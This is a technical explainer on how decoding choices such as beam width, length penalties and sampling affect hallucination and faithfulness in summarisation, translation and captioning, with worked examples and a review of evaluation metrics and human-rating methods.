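# How beam width, length penalties and other decoding choices affect the faithfulness of generated text

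## How a model's probabilities become text, and what makes text unfaithful

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text. Given a source, such as an article to summarise, a sentence to translate or a photograph to caption, the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The decoding procedure then picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again. Engineers choose the procedure and its settings after training, and the same model can produce quite different texts under different settings.

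Some generated texts contain statements that the source does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. How often they appear depends mostly on the model and its training data, but also on the decoding settings: how many candidate texts the search keeps, how it compares long candidates with short ones, where it has to stop, and whether it picks words at random.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

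The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. At each position the network computes a score for every entry, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If x is the source and y1, y2, y3 are the output tokens in order, the probability of the whole output is a product:

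P(y|x) = p(y1|x) × p(y2|x, y1) × p(y3|x, y1, y2) × ...

Each factor is the probability of one token given the source and all earlier output tokens. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-text token. The output is complete once the procedure picks this token, and the token's probability is also a factor in the product.

Products of this kind shrink quickly. Ten tokens at probability 0.5 give about 0.001, and a hundred give about 10^-30. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The ranking of texts stays the same, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number has a larger logarithm. The sums are zero or negative, and the most probable text has the sum closest to zero. The search also takes little computation, since extending a text by one token means adding one number to a running total.

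The mode is the most probable complete output. The simplest way to find it with certainty is to score every possible output, but the number of outputs grows exponentially with length. Practical decoders therefore either search a small part of that space or sample from it.

### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step and stops when that token is the end-of-text token. It is fast, but the most probable token at one step may have only poor continuations.

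Beam search keeps k partial texts at each step, where k is the beam width. It makes a candidate from each pairing of a kept text and a next token in the vocabulary, then keeps only the k candidates with the highest total score. Greedy search is beam search with k = 1.

In this example, a toy model with invented probabilities translates the French sentence "Il neige" ("it is snowing") using a beam width of 2. The first token is "It" with probability 0.60 or "Snow" with probability 0.40. The table gives the probability of each candidate's whole text so far, and "(end)" stands for the end-of-text token.

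| Step | Candidates after expansion | Kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It: 0.60; Snow: 0.40 | It; Snow |
| 2 | Snow falls: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36; It snows: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30; It is: 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27; Snow (end): 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04; It snowed: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | Snow falls; It snows |
| 3 | Snow falls (end): 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.252; It snows (end): 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18; It snows here: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12; Snow falls heavily: 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.108 | Snow falls (end); It snows (end) |

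Both kept texts have now ended, so the search stops and returns "Snow falls", with probability 0.252 (a log-probability of -1.38). Greedy search would have chosen "It", then "snows", then the end token, with a total probability of 0.18.

The pruning at step 2 discarded "It is". If "snowing" follows "It is" with probability 0.98 and the end token comes next with probability 0.99, then "It is snowing" has a probability of 0.262, higher than that of the text the search returned. A beam of width 3 would have kept "It is" and found this translation one step later. The same model has now given three translations at three beam widths. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, point out that beam search is not formally guaranteed to return the mode, or even something close to it. In this toy case the most probable translation is also the most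 natural one, but that can't be relied on with a real model.

The search stops expanding a finished text but keeps it in the beam while the others grow. Implementations differ on when to end the search. The version Meister and colleagues define runs until every kept text has ended or the search reaches a maximum number of steps. *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) gives another possible rule, to stop as soon as one of the kept texts contains an end token. In the toy example with k = 3, that rule would stop the search at step 3, when "It is snowing" still lacked its end token.

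A text's raw score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so the score cannot rise as the text grows. Comparing raw scores therefore favours shorter outputs. Most decoders correct for this with a length penalty, which usually divides the log-probability by some function of the length.

Early endings also occur in deployed systems. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation service for Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that cut some words off in the middle when the input was short. The cause was a narrow beam, which could end on a probable opening fragment of a word before the complete word had accumulated a better total score. The developers had first suspected compression of the model's weights, but the fault appeared at every numerical precision they tried. Raising the beam width from 4 to 8 removed the fault from their set of short test inputs,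 and the service now uses a width of 8.

Pruning greatly reduces computation. *iPhoneme* (2026), which decodes attempted speech from brain signals, has 42 possible symbols at each of about 19 time steps, so there are about 10^30 possible sequences. With a beam width of 128, it computes about 102,000 scores.

### Sampling

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. After "It" in the toy model, plain sampling gives "snows" 50% of the time, "is" 45% of the time and "snowed", which is the wrong tense, 5% of the time. Sampling with a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.55, 0.445 and 0.005. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy search, and when T is above 1 the probabilities move closer together. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*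 (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 the toy model keeps "snows" at 0.53 and "is" at 0.47, and "snowed" can no longer occur. The set grows as the model's probabilities become more spread out.

Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens rarer but still possible, while top-p removes them. Aboulalaâ shows why removing them matters. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Systems commonly apply temperature first and then top-p.

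### Which systems use which procedure in 2026

Beam search remains standard for tasks where the source largely determines the output, such as translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes plain beam search with widths of about 4 to 10 as still predominant in production translation systems. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives the usual reason: widths of 3 to 5 typically yield more probable outputs and better translations than greedy search, though they are slower. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026), which covers a language of north-east India, settled on a width of 4 because wider beams improved the quality score little while running time kept rising almost in proportion to the width.

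Speech recognition follows the same pattern. *ShobdoSetu* (2026), a Bengali transcription system, had a word error rate of 18.42% with greedy search and 16.75% with a beam width of 5, while the time to transcribe the test set rose from about 15 minutes to about 24. Greedy search lost words mostly by skipping noisy or muffled passages, a failure of coverage that a check for invented content alone would miss. Fine-tuned summarisers, which are models trained further on pairs of documents and summaries, also still run with beam search. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) uses several beam settings for three of them, BART, PEGASUS and T5.

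Chat systems mostly sample. Beam search does badly on open-ended text. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a story opening and used a beam width of 32, the output fell into a loop around the name of a Mexican university. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search as of 2026, and that those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use nucleus sampling by default. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens* that the standard programming interfaces of language models also commonly offer greedy search. The choice of decoding method therefore depends more on the product than on the task. A person who pastes a report into a chat window and asks for a summary will probably get a sampled one, although beam search suits summarising.

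### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world. An example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't give the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and the summary from a fine-tuned GPT model both place the election in 2016. That year is correct, but the article doesn't support it, so on this point both summaries are factual but unfaithful. If the article had misprinted the vote count, a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but not factual.

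Studies use "faithful" and "factual" differently, which affects how to read their numbers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, observe that some researchers use "factual" to mean agreement with the source, the same as "faithful". Researchers also disagree about whether adding true information that isn't in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept such an addition if it improves the summary. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats additions with caution, since a reader who has only the source cannot check them.

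Unsupported content is called an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination if it adds to it. In an intrinsic example from Ji and colleagues, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. In an extrinsic example, an article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary adds that China started them, which the article neither confirms nor excludes. Maynez and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination slightly differently, as any misuse of material from the source. For example, one output describes Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London when the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but doesn't connect them in that way. In translation studies, "hallucination" usually has a narrower meaning and refers to fluent output that has lost all connection to the source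 sentence.

Additions are more common than misuses of the source, at least in short news summaries. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries from four systems and from the journalist, and had three annotators mark the unsupported words. Counting only words that all three marked, 63% to 72% of the systems' summaries contained an addition and 17% to 20% misused something from the article. The journalists' summaries contained additions even more often, in 73% of cases, but only 7% misused the article. The annotators then checked the systems' unsupported summaries against outside references such as Wikipedia, and over 90% of the additions proved false. The systems are old, and this dataset encourages additions because its reference summaries are introductory sentences that often contain information missing from the rest of the article. Even so, the result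 is a good reason to treat an unsupported statement as probably wrong until someone has checked it.

### What ROUGE and BLEU count

Most experiments on decoding also report ROUGE, for summaries, or BLEU, for translations. Both compare the output with a human-written reference and count shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU measures what share of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

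Neither score uses the source. For the article on the mayoral nomination, one system produced a summary in which a UKIP leader named Nigel Goldsmith had been elected mayor. The first name, party and event are all wrong, but the summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. An accurate summary from another system scored higher, at 66.7, but the false one still got more than two-thirds of that score because its ordinary words matched the reference. An unsupported addition can also raise the score if it appears in the reference. The journalist wrote "2016", so the GPT model's unsupported "2016" counts as a match.

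## Measuring faithfulness before changing the decoder

ROUGE and BLEU do not use the source, so a higher score after a change of beam width or length penalty does not show that the output has become more faithful. Faithfulness needs a separate test, which is best built before changing any setting, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the measure that favours the setting one already likes.

### One model, one set of inputs, one change at a time

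A controlled comparison uses the same model, prompt and inputs in every run. It compares the output for each input under the current settings with the output after one setting has changed. If the beam width and the length penalty change together, it's impossible to tell which of them had the effect. Sampling gives different outputs each time, so a sampled setting needs several runs with different random seeds.

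Comparing decoding settings on the same inputs helps because some inputs are much harder than others. An article full of similar names and dates will cause errors under most settings, and pairing the outputs cancels out much of that difficulty. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2025) uses such pairs as training data. One model summarises each document twice, for example with greedy search and with beam search. The two summaries have similar wording, so differences in style distort the factual comparison less. Pairing also saves work, because raters can skip pairs whose outputs are identical.

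The test needs two sets of inputs, one that resembles the training data and one that doesn't, because domain shift can raise the error rate. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested captioning models on a standard split of a photo collection and on a split whose test captions paired objects that never occurred together in training. TopDown named an absent object in 8.4% of captions on the standard split and 11.3% on the shifted one. Neural Baby Talk seemed to improve, from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had access to the shifted split's images during training, which is why the second set has to be new to every component of the system.

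### How the automatic measures work

An example from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) shows how the measures differ. An article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. A faulty summary gives the approval date as 2014.

FactCC treats faithfulness as entailment, meaning that the source implies the statement. It is a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, that takes the source and one summary sentence and labels the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent". Kryscinski and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) and trained it on artificial examples. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022),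 they made the inconsistent examples by negating a sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun, and used machine translation to paraphrase the consistent ones. FactCC reached a weighted accuracy of 74%, against about 52% for the same kind of model trained on general entailment data. The wrong date in the Ebola summary resembles a swap from the training data, so FactCC has a good chance of catching it. FactCC does badly on highly abstractive summaries. It is also hard to simulate every type of real error, according to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021).

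DAE (dependency arc entailment) checks smaller units. A parser splits the sentence into grammatical links between words, such as "approved" and "FDA" or "approved" and "2014", and a classifier tests each link against the source. Only the link to "2014" should fail here. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, count a sentence as wrong if any link fails, so their DAE score is an error rate and lower is better.

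QuestEval belongs to a family of measures based on question answering. One model writes questions about key phrases in the summary, and another answers them from the source. If the summary gives the date 2014, the question might be "When did the FDA approve the first Ebola vaccine?" The answer from the source is 2019, and the mismatch lowers the score. These measures are slow because they run several models, and a badly worded question or a wrong answer can make the score inaccurate.

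BS-Fact measures similarity. It is the precision part of BERTScore, with the source in place of a reference summary. A language model converts every token into a vector that depends on its context, and the score is

BS-Fact = average over summary tokens i of [ highest cosine similarity between i and any source token ]

Since "2014" occurs in the article, every word of the faulty summary has a close match there, and the BS-Fact score would stay high. BS-Fact scores also fall in a narrow range. When Wan and colleagues ran one model on one dataset with greedy search, beam search and sampling, the average BS-Fact scores were between 91.8 and 94.2, while the FactCC scores ranged from 54 to 84.

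For image captions the usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIR covers 80 object types. Software uses a list of synonyms to map words to these types ("player" becomes "person"), then checks them against the image's object labels and human-written captions. One model captioned a photo "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. One of the caption's three objects is absent, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored only 0.54. CHAIR cannot detect a wrong colour or action, or any object outside its 80 types.

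### How closely these scores follow human judgment

Pagnoni and colleagues built the FRANK benchmark to compare such measures. It contains 2,250 summaries with human labels for each sentence. The summaries come from five systems on CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset with summaries of about three sentences, and four on XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues also used. Annotators found at least one factual error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones.

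That difference can make a useless measure look good. One that simply gave every CNN/DailyMail summary a higher score than every XSum summary would correlate with human judgment over the pooled data without detecting a single error. Pagnoni and colleagues saw something close to this with FEQA, another question-answering measure. Its scores rose with human ratings across the whole benchmark but hardly at all within any one system and dataset. They therefore use partial correlations, which remove the effects of system and dataset. Wan and colleagues give these values for FRANK's test set, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

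| Measure | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| BS-Fact | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| QuestEval | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Weighted combination of all four | 0.42 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in human ratings, and one of 0.07 for less than 1%. In Pagnoni and colleagues' results, ROUGE-1 reached 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum, where it beat both FactCC and DAE. They suggest that the entailment measures do poorly on XSum because so many of its errors add information from outside the article. DAE looks better if only the ranking of summaries matters, since its rank correlation on XSum was 0.33. Wan and colleagues fitted the weights of their combined measure to human judgments, and it beat each single measure on both datasets.

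These correlations are for individual summaries. Averaging over thousands of outputs evens out random errors but not a consistent bias, such as scoring copied wording too highly. Measures can also disagree about which decoder is better. For the same model on XSum, greedy search did slightly better on FactCC and beam search did slightly better on DAE, and neither difference is very reliable. The evidence is firmer when several measures that work in different ways all change in the same direction.

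### Language models as judges

The current alternative is to have a language model judge whether the output is faithful to the source. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that this measure commonly correlates best with human judgment.

LLM-AggreFact is a broad public test of faithfulness checkers, with 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for their company's system, which combines three models, and almost the same for the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026. The 95% interval for their score is about two points wide, so small differences between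 checkers mean little. On the CNN/DailyMail part, the six best-ranked single models scored 64% to 68% and the combined system scored 76%. On XSum, all of them scored between 75% and 79%.

Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested judges on answers, summaries and other texts that six language models had written from given sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's Decider, a cheap model that returns only a label and a probability, both scored about 82.7%. Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. The rate that a judge reports is

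reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If 45% of outputs contain a hallucination, the measured rate would be 33% with Decider and 58% with GPT-6 Sol, so settings should be compared using the same judge. If a better setting cuts the true rate to 40%, the measured rate would fall by about 3.3 points with either judge, instead of 5. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), as long as the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same under both settings. These rates will differ if one setting produces longer texts or copies more, and the judge is sensitive to either.

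Hallucination detectors are much less accurate on hard cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. The best of twelve detectors reached 58% balanced accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 56%. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a newer model, o3-mini, reached 84% on the same benchmark with human-annotated examples in its prompt, and more examples made the judge better at finding hallucinations. If a few dozen annotated outputs from the system being tested are available, adding them to the judge's prompt is worth trying.

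### Human ratings

Human ratings are the standard for all these measures, but they also contain errors. Wan and colleagues drew 200 articles from each dataset and had three paid online workers rate each summary. One star meant a major factual error, serious enough for a newspaper to print a correction, two stars meant a minor error, and three stars meant no error. They used the majority rating for each summary, and the faithfulness score was the share of summaries with three stars. Workers first had to pass a test in which they described the errors in three summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.57 on XSum.

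Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators judge each sentence separately, because rating whole summaries in a pilot gave lower agreement and didn't show where the errors were. Annotators took a tutorial, had to score above 85% on a test, and were checked with planted errors throughout the work. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58 by Fleiss' kappa, and on average 91% of annotators sided with the majority. In a small sample, agreement between the majority verdict and an expert was 0.86.

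Sentence-level rating also avoids a bias that *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found in the labels of widely used benchmarks. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. But on two of four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average verdict over sentences more closely than this strict rule, whichever of five judge models supplied the verdicts. Results on the other two were mixed. Zhang, Feng and Zhou then checked sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and between 50% and 89% of them, depending on the benchmark, were unsupported.

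The choice of raters also affects how well a judge appears to measure faithfulness. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. For consistency with the source, one language-model judge correlated 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowd. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their scores depended on the article and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary. A comparison of decoding settings needs raters who notice differences between summaries of the same article. The experts had also seen each other's scores before a second round, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as skill. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives alpha values of 0.64 and 0.53 for two other judges against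 experts on consistency, about the level of agreement among Wan and colleagues' workers.

Even experts disagree on borderline cases. Bao and colleagues used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. When they first rated independently, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion it rose sharply, to 0.75 for clear cases but only 0.58 when harmless and questionable additions were also counted. A rating guide should therefore specify whether a true but unsupported addition is an error.

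*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is a good current example of how to measure faithfulness. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing which system wrote it. Faithfulness had its own scale, separate from informativeness, coherence and conciseness, because fluent prose can raise a single overall score. The study required an alpha of at least 0.7. It also used language models as judges, but excluded each model's scores for its own summaries.

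### How many outputs to rate

On XSum, Wan and colleagues' raters found 45.0% of greedy summaries free of errors and 43.5% of beam-search summaries. That is 90 and 87 summaries out of 200. The standard error of a percentage p from n outputs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.035

or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 52% for greedy search. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, more than three times the observed gap of 1.5. The ratings can't show which setting is better.

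Pairing reduces the uncertainty because only the articles on which the verdicts differ contribute to it. Suppose 12 articles were right only with greedy search and 9 only with beam search. The difference is still 3 articles, or 1.5 points, but its standard error is roughly √(12 + 9)/200, or 2.3 points, which is larger than the difference itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points at the usual 5% level, a study would need about 17,000 outputs per setting with independent samples, or about 3,500 pairs if the verdicts differ on a tenth of the articles. A study with 200 independent outputs per setting would have the same chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points.

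Automatic measures can score a whole test set with little effort. On XSum's 11,334 test articles, the standard error of a rate near 45% is only about half a percentage point, but that doesn't account for the measure's mistakes. A workable plan is to run an automatic judge on all outputs, have people rate a few hundred pairs, and check that the two sets of ratings agree on the direction of any difference.

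### Output length and copying

A decoding setting can look more faithful than it is because it produces shorter output. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, 34% of four-sentence summaries and 19% of two-sentence summaries contain at least one. A setting that shortens summaries from four sentences to two would therefore lower the share of summaries with an error by 15 points without making any sentence more reliable.

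Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, show how strongly CHAIR depends on length. They asked the same model for detailed image descriptions with greedy search and changed only the maximum number of tokens:

| Limit | Average length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 97.2 | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% |
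| 64 tokens | 54.9 | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% |

The shorter captions look more than twice as good on CHAIRs, but they leave out many more of the objects in the picture. CHAIRi, which already divides by the number of objects mentioned, also halves, so the later parts of the long captions must have had a higher error rate than the earlier ones. The token limit can even reverse the ranking of two settings. Greedy search had a lower CHAIRs than beam search at 512 tokens but a higher one at 64.

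Length can also bias ratings in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that raters who judge a text by its overall impression may let one bad sentence in a long summary pass, and the scores from Narayanan's judge also varied with summary length. It is therefore worth reporting the average length with every result, and errors per sentence as well as per output. For captions, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions is worth reporting alongside CHAIR.

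The other property is copying. A summariser that lifts whole sentences from the article rarely contradicts it. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in only 26% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries from the pointer-generator network, an older system with a mechanism for copying words, against 74% for a similar system without one. The rate for BART, a much stronger model, was 27%. On XSum, where summaries need more rephrasing, over 96% of the pointer-generator network's summaries contained errors.

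Copying can raise a faithfulness score even if the number of errors stays the same. Suppose that every sentence under two settings is correct, and that a measure accepts all copied sentences but only 70% of correct paraphrases. If the share of copied sentences rises from 30% to 60%, the score climbs from 79% to 88%. BS-Fact is prone to this because a copied word has a near-perfect match in the source, and FactCC is prone to it because it is weak on abstractive summaries. Copied words can also form a false statement. In another of Pagnoni and colleagues' examples, the article describes scientists sequencing the virus's DNA and finally running successful trials, and the faulty summary uses much the same words but reverses the order of the events.

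A simple check for copying is to record, for each setting, the share of output words that belong to a run of four or more words also found in the source. Wan and colleagues plotted MINT, a score that is higher for summaries that share less wording with the source, against the human ratings. The more faithful settings tended to copy more, but they gained much more in faithfulness than they lost in rephrasing.

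## Why the most probable text can be unsupported

Beam search looks for a highly probable text, and a wider beam usually finds a more probable one. That text may not be the one the source best supports, because a text's probability also depends on how well each word predicts the next and on what the training data contained. A text's probability is also lower when there are many ways to say the same thing. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to find a text that scores well for reasons unrelated to the source.

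Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where an output unrelated to the source is easy to recognise. The models date mostly from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards.

### Unrelated text becomes easier to continue

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English model on medical texts and tested it on IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("we found him") as "Do not pass it." It translated a verse of the Koran that warns against listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. Raters judged about a third of the translations from the unfamiliar fields to be hallucinations, meaning at least partly fluent but unrelated in content, compared with 1% to 2% of the translations of medical texts.

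To explain this, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct human translation of a source sentence and to a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They averaged the token probabilities at each position over many sentences.

On the unfamiliar texts, the model gave the correct translations clearly higher probability than random medical sentences only at the first few positions. After that, the tokens of a random sentence were about as probable, and sometimes more so. Once an irrelevant sentence has begun, its later tokens therefore lose little or no probability for ignoring the source.

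On medical texts, the later positions looked similar, but the model gave the first few tokens of a correct translation a much larger advantage over those of an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence was so far behind from the start that it was unlikely to stay in the beam or catch up.

An example with invented probabilities shows how an unsupported text can be the most probable one. A supported text and an unsupported text each have four tokens, the last of which is the end-of-text token. Each token of the supported text has a probability of 0.5. The first token of the unsupported text has a probability of 0.1, and the other three have 0.9 each. Every other possible token has a probability below 0.1 at every step. The table gives the probability of each text after each token.

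| Step | Supported text | Unsupported text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0729 |

Greedy search takes the 0.5 token at step 1 and returns the supported text. A beam of width 2 keeps both texts. At step 2, the unsupported text scores 0.09, while its best rival, the supported first token followed by some other word, scores less than 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. At step 4 the unsupported text overtakes the supported one, and beam search returns it. Length normalisation makes no difference here, because both texts have four tokens.

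More generally, let a and b be the probabilities of the first token in the supported and the unsupported text, and p and q the probabilities of each later token. After n tokens the unsupported text is ahead if

(n − 1) × ln(q/p) > ln(a/b)

In the example, ln(q/p) is 0.59 and ln(a/b) is 1.61, so the unsupported text needs only three later tokens to overtake the supported text. If its first token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would not overtake until the twelfth token, and a beam of width 2 would almost certainly have dropped it at the first. Familiar texts are roughly like this second case.

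The example exaggerates the advantage of the later tokens. In Wang and Sennrich's averages, the two kinds of text scored about equally at later positions, so a typical distractor would still have the lower total score. But a search returns the highest-scoring text it finds, and some unrelated sentences score well above the average. Hallucinations did become more common in Wang and Sennrich's ratings as the beam widened.

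Meister and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. With base-2 logarithms, each of the four tokens in the supported text has a surprise of 1 bit, for a total of 4 bits. The unsupported text has one token at 3.3 bits and three at 0.15, for a total of about 3.8. An exact search for the most probable text minimises this total, so it can select a text with one very surprising token if the later tokens are predictable enough to keep the total low. Narrow beams usually prune such a text at its surprising token.

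When Meister and colleagues added penalties for high surprise to the search score, translation quality stayed almost constant as the beam widened. At a width of 500, BLEU was about 36 with the penalties and 14.7 without them. This supports the idea that wide beams do harm by letting in texts with a surprising step, although BLEU does not measure whether those texts were hallucinations. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites Cohen and Beck's finding that wide beams often produce an unlikely beginning followed by an almost certain continuation.

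### Exposure bias

Wang and Sennrich trace the confidence at later positions to teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which the model predicts each token of a human translation from the source and the correct earlier tokens. When the model generates text, the earlier tokens are its own output and may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the earlier tokens are always correct in training, the model can learn to rely on them too much and on the source too little. For example, "use machines" is a good guess after "Do not drive or", whatever the German sentence means.

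*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related weakness in tasks that require planning, where a correct prefix often reveals the later tokens, so the model can predict them without having learned the plan. The crucial early token, on which everything after it depends, then gets too little training signal.

Wang and Sennrich tested their explanation by adding a second stage of training, called minimum risk training. The model samples several translations, and training raises the probability of those closer to the reference, so the model learns from its own output. On the unfamiliar texts, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. The gap between correct translations and distractors at later positions also widened. This is good evidence that the training method is part of the cause, but most of the hallucinations remained. Minimum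 risk training also optimises a score close to BLEU, so some of the improvement may not come from removing exposure bias.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. Wang and Sennrich themselves cite Wu and colleagues, who consider its role overstated and attribute part of the loss of accuracy late in a sentence to linguistic features. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists later work that questions how large the effect is in open-ended generation. Eikema and Aziz object that researchers have studied it only with beam search and similar methods, which push the output away from the kind of text the model was trained on. On this view, decoding causes part of the problem attributed to training.

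Some newer measurements show errors building up. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small model that handles text and images with the larger model it learned from, using 1,000 answers longer than 100 tokens. The difference between the two models accumulated faster when the small model continued its own text than when it continued the correct text, and the gap grew with length. However, this difference does not measure how many statements are unsupported. For summarisation, *BRIDO* (2025) names exposure bias as a major source of hallucination but cites Wang and Sennrich's translation study for the link. The evidence linking exposure bias to hallucination is therefore strongest for translation under domain shift.

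### Copies of the source

Errors in the training data can produce the same pattern of an unlikely start and an easy continuation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source in 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two large training sets. They counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the two sentences combined appeared in both. Such pairs come from automatically collected web pages, which may contain untranslated text.

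Their English-French model also produced copies, and it did so more often with wider beams:

| Beam width | Outputs that copy the source |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

The increase is small, but Ott and colleagues showed where it comes from. They measured the average probability at each position when the model was forced to copy the source sentence. The first copied word was very improbable, with a probability about equal to the rate of copies in the training data. After three tokens, each further copied word was almost certain. A narrow beam therefore usually drops the copy at the first word, while a beam wide enough to keep it for a few steps will often return it.

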